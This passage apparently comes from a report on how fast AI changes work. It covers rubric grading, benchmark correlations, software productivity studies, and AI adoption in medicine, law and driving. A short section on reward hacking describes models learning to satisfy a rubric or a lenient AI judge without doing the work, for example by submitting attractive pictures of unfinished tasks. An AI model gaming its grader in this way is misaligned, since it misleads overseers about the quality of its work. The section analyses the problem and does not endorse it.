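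Ball asked five people to assess 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on general questions, such as whether a response was good medical advice, and 85% of the time on more specific ones, such as whether it recommended only approved drugs and warned about dangerous combinations. Agreement reached 99% when they ran a program that checked the outputs against a written policy and reported its result.

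The last figure is close to inevitable, because people who report the output of the same program have little to disagree about. Agreement between assessors also cannot settle whether experts can write down enough of what makes work good. Assessors could agree that a response recommends only approved drugs and gives every warning, even if it chooses the wrong drug for the patient.

In Ball's own training method, software corrects any part of a response that breaks a requirement on the list, then trains the model on the corrected version. He reports 81% fewer violations than with a standard method based on people's preferences, across 109,500 examples in six fields. This is weak evidence, because Ball works for the company that developed the method and a violation means only a breach of the written requirements. He accepts that written requirements cannot specify some qualities, such as humour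 and beautiful prose.

According to Ball, DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs from a grader that marked them against explicit standards. The grader had to list the faults it found, and a further check looked for faults it had made up. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. But a step in a proof is either valid or invalid, even when no simple program can determine which, while there is often no definite answer to whether a business strategy is wise.

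### Models that learn to please the grader

A rubric leaves room for reward hacking. Suppose a company grades customer-service replies on four equally weighted requirements, one of which is asking whether the customer is satisfied. A reply that solves the problem but doesn't ask this earns 75%, while a reply that meets all four requirements without solving the problem earns 100%. Training on these scores would make the useless reply more common.

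Longer training can make this worse. Ball cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who found that as a model trained against a learned grader, its score from that grader kept rising while an independent measure of quality began to fall. DeepSeek limited its use of learned graders for the same reason. Graders are also easier to fool when the work is hard to inspect. For example, a model trained against the Remote Labor Index's lenient AI judge could have learned to submit more attractive pictures of unfinished work.

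The chat experiment gives some idea of the size of the problem over a short period of training. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model's responses were typically about 730 tokens long, compared with about 440 for versions trained against an answer check. People often prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds little. But after the researchers adjusted the Arena-Hard results for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for the mathematics-trained one, so length explains little of the difference.

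Changing the judge made more difference. When Yin and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge the same contests, the chat-trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model still did better, but its odds of winning fell from 3.7 to 2.9 times those of the mathematics-trained model. On Arena-Hard this ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.4.

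Part, but not all, of the measured gain therefore seems to depend on the first judge's preferences. The researchers used no human judges, so they would not have detected a preference that both language models share.

### One ability or many

The main statistical argument that AI's abilities are general rests on the pattern of scores across benchmarks. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the same is true of AI models, a lead in mathematics might be an early sign of gains everywhere.

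Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum explained about half the variation. Every benchmark, including those for science, programming, mathematics and games, had a positive weight of similar size in that sum.

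The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It got its name because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch treats this as slight evidence that transfer has limits.

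A separate analysis by Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. The small gap suggests that skill in mathematics and code is not very different from the other skills benchmarks measure.

However, time alone can produce correlations like these. Among children aged five to 15, the taller ones generally know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Newer AI models are likewise better at most things, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason. Comparing models released within the same few months would be more informative, but there are fewer models to compare.

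Statisticians have not agreed on the number of factors either. *ADELE technical blog* mentions two studies from 2023, one that found a single general factor in language models and one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The number depends on which tests and models researchers include.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models get better at many things together because AI companies pay to improve each ability. Heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries suggests the contingent world, though companies might also buy such tasks expecting general improvement.

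Hanson's bet on little transfer rests on a similar distinction. He favours the explanation that clever people's brains are faster and more reliable at using a large library of methods that everyone inherits, over the explanation that clever people have a few general methods that help them learn anything. If he is right, an AI that improved itself enormously at mathematics and code would not learn most other jobs much faster, and would still take decades to spread through much of the economy.

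The experiments with Qwen and Gemma fit Hanson's picture of a library fairly well, since practice mostly changed which existing methods the models used. But language models have also learned much of what people have written, including on law and medicine. If practice in mathematics makes a model more reliable at using that knowledge, the gains could still be broad, though we can't tell from Hanson's analogy with people whether they will be.

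The philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among 14 common mistakes in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A forecast with a single date treats progress as one curve. AI might be less capable at work that is hard to check than at code, and improve at it more slowly. The date when AI could do all human work would then depend on the slowest field.

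Cheng and colleagues measured something like this on a small scale. As Qwen was trained on mathematics, each doubling of computing power added about 3.9 points on AIME 2024, 3.2 on the planning test and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Points on different tests are not equivalent, and a program can mark all three tests. Still, skill that carried over from mathematics grew at very different rates in different fields, and the researchers could predict it less reliably than skill at mathematics itself.

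Epoch suggests using an unusual benchmark that no company has trained for to help tell which of the two worlds we are in. If scores on it rose with general ability, the deep world would be more likely. But outsiders don't know what AI companies have put in their training data, so they cannot be sure that no company has trained for a given test. In the contingent world, models could keep getting better at almost everything, but only while companies could afford each improvement separately.

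## Software, where AI is strongest

AI companies train their models directly on code, so software development does not depend on transfer. It also faces few of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since programmers don't need a licence and most software doesn't need a regulator's approval. The tools have spread quickly too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day, and notes that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it.

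Software is therefore a good test of the three views. If programmers write much more code but their companies produce only a little more software, weak models, regulation and lack of access cannot explain much of the gap, so the cause must lie in the work other than writing code.

### From request to release

Suppose a customer asks an accounting software company for a button that downloads a year's invoices. Someone records the request as an issue, an entry in the company's task list, and someone decides whether it is worth doing. A programmer writes the code and saves it in steps called commits. She then opens a pull request to ask her colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main program. A reviewer reads the code, perhaps asks for revisions, and approves it. The company later packages the merged changes into a release, and customers still have to notice the button and use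 it.

AI's time savings in software come mostly from writing code. He et al. studied development at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. They compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for the size of the pull request. The AI-written ones took about 3% less time to get from the first commit to a pull request. A human reviewer's first response then took about 15% longer to arrive, and the time from that response to a decision was about 20% longer.

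The 3% probably understates the time saved, because an agent can write most of the code before the first commit. The labels may also reflect differences in the work, for example if developers give AI the harder changes. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where changes wait than of why they wait.

### More code, a little more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data came from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams, and covered about 300 million work events, including code submissions, completed tasks and meetings.

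Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some needed longer for security checks and legal approval. Chen and Stratton used these differences in timing to estimate the tools' effects, a method known as staggered difference-in-differences. If pull requests rose by 25% at a firm after it adopted a tool, and by 10% over the same months at firms without the tool, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. This works only if pull requests would have grown at the same rate in both groups without AI. That assumption would fail if a firm bought AI agents because it was about to expand, though Chen and Stratton argue that the length of the approval process had little to do with a firm's growth prospects.

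AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised code output by 5% to 12%, depending on the measure, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, pull requests by 23% and commits by 20%. These are averages for whole firms, including employees who did not use the tools, so regular users probably gained more.

The number of issues firms resolved, which counts work only once it is in use, rose too little to distinguish from chance. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether firms had moved on to bigger tasks, they also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change. They attribute the small increase to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

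*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools unnoticed. The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches.

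| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work unattended add more commits. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rise by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Part of the increase may come from people adopting tools just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is far below the 109% rise for supervised agents, so busy periods cannot explain most of the effect on coding.

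The rise in releases was 20% overall but differed widely between tools. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's supervised agent published about 1% more and users of OpenAI's Codex showed no increase. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may attract more skilled programmers.

#### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a version of the weak-links model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If human effort stays fixed and the previous stage produces x times as much as before, the next stage produces

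[0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. They chose the numbers to fit the autocomplete results, and the exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, or strong complementarity. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines of code. The formula turns this into 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases.

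Even unlimited code, with x infinite at the first stage, would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, agents must also be helping with work that comes after writing the code. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the stages in between, where agents did much better than the formula predicts. However, the model is very simple, and a good fit to five numbers from one kind of tool is only suggestive.

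#### Apps that few people use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, because a release is not necessarily useful to anyone. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled over a similar period. On Google's Android store, a long decline in new apps partly reversed.

Total use of the new apps did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling on all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

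The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them. Faster code review would not solve either problem. But these app store figures exclude software that businesses write for themselves or sell to one another, such as a tool that saves a hospital's clerks an hour a day.

### A company that set out to double its output

Averages across hundreds of firms include many that changed little about how they work. The company that He and colleagues studied made an unusually determined effort to change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on their spending on AI tools.

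At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Not all of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

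The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence that developers weren't splitting one change into two, even though a target like this encourages it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured the value of the additional code, and AI tools can write more code than necessary. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, or more than tenfold per pull request.

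Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The company responded mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
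| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |

Human reviewers did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that people commented on took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

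Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to understand later. Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, found signs of worse quality among 22,000 developers it followed up to May 2026. Bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and review times had all grown several times faster than individual output, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. Faros has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a remedy for such problems, but the result is compatible with that of He and colleagues, who had no data on incidents.

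### Trials of individual developers

Randomised trials avoid the bias that can arise when people choose whether to adopt AI, but they have lagged behind the technology. In three company trials of autocomplete covering 4,867 developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that access to the tool increased completed tasks by 26%, with a wide margin of error.

METR found the opposite in a trial from the first half of 2025, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to make them faster.

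The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded in a progress report that more recent models do speed developers up materially.

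Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The original trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The trial and the survey covered different groups of people, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

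### Jobs and pay

Some firms have announced layoffs because of AI, and others have announced more hiring. Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents had no significant effect on firms' employment up to March 2026. Their results rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9% relative to other firms. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so engineering teams could have shrunk by a tenth without the study detecting it.

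This comparison would also miss a change that affected all firms alike, for example if many hired less because they expected better AI soon. A headcount cannot show whether firms are hiring fewer beginners.

Stable employment makes sense if programmers write more code but firms finish few extra tasks, since people still have to do the remaining work. Demirer thinks firms should make their teams smaller, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school. He does not assume this means fewer jobs, because a firm could keep all its developers and run more teams, or retrain some for the later stages.

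There is less evidence about pay, since Chen and Stratton's main results cover employment, not wages. AI could lower pay by making the ability to write routine code less scarce, or raise it by giving experienced reviewers more to do. If review is the main bottleneck, skilled reviewers' pay should rise relative to that of junior programmers. Salary records by role and experience could be used to test this, although AI review might reduce demand for human reviewers before the pay gap became large.

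### Slow diffusion or early adjustment

Supporters of the normal-technology view can argue that software is close to the best case for AI, and that even here most of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. Those who expect fast change can reply that firms have had capable agents for little more than a year, and that automated review will clear the queue of code that automated writing created.

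The studies support part of each argument. They show that bottlenecks are large, but not how long they will last. The company in He and colleagues' study rebuilt its review process within months, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But the company had an unlimited AI budget and a chief technology officer who made AI a priority, and few companies have both.

Old code may be a longer-lasting obstacle. In the parts of the company's software created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older parts the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Age may not be the only reason for the difference, because the newer code also used more modern programming languages. METR's first trial found a slowdown on mature projects. Banks, airlines and governments run a lot of old software that they cannot quickly replace.

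The pace of AI's impact also depends on why the gains grow over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and twice as many after nine. They attribute much of this growth to experience with the tools. If they are right, each firm that adopts AI will need several months to catch up, however good the models are. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect levelled off for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If better models are the main cause, firms could gain from each new one almost at once.

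Neither explanation is well established. Demirer and colleagues had only about a month of data after that release. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from the general growth in AI use. When they ran the same test on a month without a new model, they found an equally large apparent effect.

Automated review would settle much of the dispute if it could do everything human review does. Finding faults is the part of review most similar to the verifiable tasks on which models improve fastest. But a reviewer also learns how the program works and judges whether the change is what the customer wanted, and someone has to take responsibility if the change fails. Unit tests cannot do these things, and it is unclear how much firms lose when people do less of them. The harm might not appear until an important system breaks and no one understands it.

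The most useful experiment would give programming teams the same AI coding tools and randomly choose some teams to merge changes after only an AI review. Researchers would compare how many customer requests each group completed over a year or two, how many serious failures it had and how long they took to fix. If the teams with AI-only review completed many more requests without more failures, the current backlog of code awaiting human review would look like a temporary delay while companies adapt to AI. If those teams merged more code but completed about as many requests as the others, the bottleneck would have moved to deciding what to build, testing it with customers or persuading them to use it.

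Existing records could give an earlier indication. In Chen and Stratton's data, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the number of resolved issues by at most 12%, so no more than about half of the gain led to finished work. Repeating the calculation each year for the same firms would show whether that share is rising. If firms are merely adjusting to agents, it should rise quickly, and first in the firms that adopted them earliest. Researchers would also need records of how much customers use and pay for new software, because a firm could complete twice as many feature requests without customers using the new features.

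## What has held AI back in medicine, law and driving

Hospitals, law firms and taxi operators have less freedom than software companies to use new tools, so their experience is better evidence of why AI might change other fields slowly. Slow adoption supports the normal-technology view if the system was good enough for the work. If it was not, slow adoption was sensible and fits better with the view that AI's gains are concentrated where work is easy to check.

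### The Epic sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems supplies medical record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts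 were right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although they sometimes miss it. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think the company had made an error in its analysis.

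The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the result depended on timing.

| Scores included | Chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

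Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so a warning would have been most useful before then, when the model did little better than chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, blame this failure partly on complexity. The model used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and they consider this kind of mistake hard to catch in complex models. But Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression, one of the simple methods they contrast with modern AI. The inputs and the definition of success were at fault, and they would have undermined a simple model as well as a complex one.

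Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The alerts may have prompted some of the tests and treatments that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. However, sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced it.

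Most of the new model's alerts are still false, because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients in the study developed it. Of 10,000 such patients, 180 would have sepsis, and the model, set to catch 60% of cases, would find 108. It would also flag about 4% of the other 9,820, or roughly 390 people, so only about one alert in five would be right.

Even so, alerts can help if a hospital responds to them well. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, published in 2022, emergency doctors and pharmacists saw warnings from Epic's software. Their patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. Given the date, the trial probably used the weaker first version of the software.

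So the first version spread widely before it was good enough, which we would not expect on either view. The second version is a better example of slow adoption. It beat the first on every measure at all four health systems, but in August 2025, three years after its release, 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original. The reason isn't clear from these numbers, though adjusting the new model to local patients takes work that a busy hospital may put off.

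### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. Reading scans seemed ideal for AI because the images are digital and plentiful and the diagnosis is often definite. A year later a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 AI medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

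Demand for radiologists has grown anyway. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 that year, 48% more than in 2015. Official projections are for employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

One reason is that the models do only a small part of the work. Most detect a single condition in a single kind of scan. About 60% of the models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that radiologists read. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that wrongly flags surgical staples as bleeding. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*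 (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

Rules and insurance have also held AI back in medicine. The FDA lets a company sell a tool that assists a doctor if the tool performs as well as products already on the market. A tool that works without a doctor must also recognise and reject scans it cannot handle. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. But IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, works without a doctor, and its maker promises to compensate clinics that follow the label's instructions for its errors.

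Experts disagree about which of these obstacles matters most now. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* rejects this and says AI is not ready to replace them at any meaningful scale. A hospital could test Katz's claim by having the best current system read every scan for several months, including blurred and unusual ones, while radiologists read the same scans without seeing its answers. If the system made serious errors no more often than they did, the remaining obstacles would be mostly legal.

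AI that reads scans better would not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut that time to zero, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Demand could absorb that increase. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, scans became faster to read, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that an ageing population already needs more scans than radiologists can read.

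But the 36% figure may be out of date. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading took 80% of their time, instant reading would let each handle five times as many scans, and demand would be much less likely to keep up.

### AI note-taking

AI scribes record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note for the medical record. *Beyond human ears* reports that more than 7,000 doctors at one large health system used them in over 2.5 million appointments within 14 months. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's experience, attributes much of this growth to clinicians who wanted relief from paperwork. The doctor still reviews, edits and signs each note, so nobody had to settle who would be responsible for it.

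AI scribes save doctors little time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial led by Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or their usual way of working. According to a summary of the trial, doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, cites a study at several sites in which scribes saved 13.4 minutes of work on medical records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. That is under 3% of an eight-hour day, and doctors saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

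Doctors seem to value the tools for more than the time they save. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of participants who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study had no control group, so some of the fall may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. Lukac's trial did have a control group, and doctors with either scribe rated their workload as lighter. Rebecca Mishuris led a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. She doubts that the modest time savings fully explain the change in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

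AI scribes are therefore a clear case of rapid adoption in medicine but weak evidence that AI will soon let hospitals treat many more patients. Similarly, in software, much more code led to only slightly more finished work.

### Legal practice

In law, the best AI systems still fail most realistic assignments when they work alone. The best agent completed about a quarter of the legal tasks in APEX-Agents, and when GDPx came out, every model scored zero in law. These results support the view that AI is not yet good enough, at least for unsupervised work. They are weaker evidence about how well AI can help a lawyer who asks for a first draft and corrects it.

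Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, and judges have penalised lawyers who filed such citations. Even if only 1% of a model's citations were false and its errors were independent, a brief with 40 citations would contain at least one false citation about a third of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Software can catch many of these errors by looking up each case in a database. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, because someone has to read the case and lawyers may disagree about what it means. Wei's verifier's law would predict that AI companies will eliminate invented cases well before they eliminate misleading citations of real ones.

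The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, so AI saves time only if checking its draft is faster than writing one. Confidentiality is another obstacle. A contract that forbids the AI company to keep clients' documents protects those clients and makes it easier for a law firm to adopt AI, but it also prevents the company from training on examples of the work it would most like its models to learn.

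Hourly billing can discourage a law firm from using AI even if the firm trusts the model. Suppose a task takes ten hours at $300 an hour. If AI reduces it to six hours, the firm earns $1,800 instead of $3,000, unless it finds other work for the remaining four hours. A firm that charges a fixed $3,000 keeps its full fee and saves four hours. A company's own legal department also benefits, because it pays its lawyers a salary.

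Researchers could use this difference to find out what is holding AI back. Firms that bill by the hour, fixed-fee firms and company legal departments can all buy the same models. If fixed-fee firms and company departments used AI much more than hourly firms did for similar work, that would suggest hourly billing is an important obstacle. If all three used it sparingly, poor reliability or fear of liability would be a better explanation.

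### Self-driving cars

The most dangerous situations on the road are rare, so a car can drive well for a long time before anyone discovers a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would still have about a 5% chance, or e^(−3), of covering 300 million miles without a death. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than two years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. Developers also keep changing the software, so the early miles may be weak evidence of how safe the latest version is.

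Less serious accidents provide evidence sooner. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California that quarter, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although it drove more. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state's regulator has published such figures. It isn't directly comparable with ordinary crash statistics, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, while those statistics leave out many small bumps. Waymo's staff also helped its cars remotely about once every 200 miles.

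Companies and regulators extend robotaxi service one area at a time. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission expanded Waymo's permitted area to 18 counties, and Waymo said it would begin service there gradually. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Service can also shrink. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August fell about 9% below June's level.

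Growth has still been fast. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has slowed in California, where the service is more mature. The company gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, a pace that doubles ridership every 20 months.

Waymo's total remains tiny compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Uber's drivers complete more than a million passenger trips an hour, so Waymo's weekly total in March equalled about half an hour of Uber trips. Waymo had around 3,000 cars, each giving about 24 rides a day. At that rate, ten million rides a week would take 60,000 cars, and someone would have to build, charge, clean and repair them.

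For most of the past two decades, driverless cars spread slowly because they were not good enough. Today the best ones can carry paying passengers without a driver, and their spread depends more on permission, the supply of cars and demand than on capability. Demand may already be a limit in California, where Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the third quarter without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than the number of customers, although the company may also have been preparing for new areas. Capability still matters, since federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

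### Which obstacles better AI could remove

The table sorts the obstacles in the three fields by kind. The last column is a judgement about what would happen if AI improved and nothing else changed.

| Obstacle | Medicine | Law | Driving | Would better AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Most imaging models detect one condition | Agents fail most realistic assignments | Cars still need remote help in some situations | Yes |
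| Reliability | Accuracy falls at new hospitals, and most sepsis alerts are false | Models cite false or irrelevant cases | Serious failures are rare and hard to find | Mostly, but proof takes time |
| Data access | Hospitals hold the records, and some patient groups have few scans | Client documents are confidential | Dangerous events produce few examples | Partly, if models need fewer examples |
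| Liability | Malpractice policies exclude software that works alone | The lawyer who signs is responsible | The operator may have to pay for crashes | No, though fewer errors would make insurance cheaper |
| Regulation | The FDA demands more of tools that work without a doctor | Courts and professional bodies set the rules | Regulators approve service by area | No, though a good record would help |
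| Organisation | Staff need time and procedures to respond to alerts | Hourly billing penalises faster work | Fleets need vehicles, depots and mechanics | No |

Some obstacles depend on others. An insurer may exclude AI diagnoses because it fears a faulty program could harm thousands of patients. If years of use show that this is unlikely, the insurer has a reason to reconsider. Better AI would begin that process, but the insurer would still have to wait for the evidence. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco that developing a medical AI tool, testing it on patients and getting approval can take around eight years. A model that was excellent from the start could shorten development but would still need the trials.

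### Whether high-stakes fields are always slow

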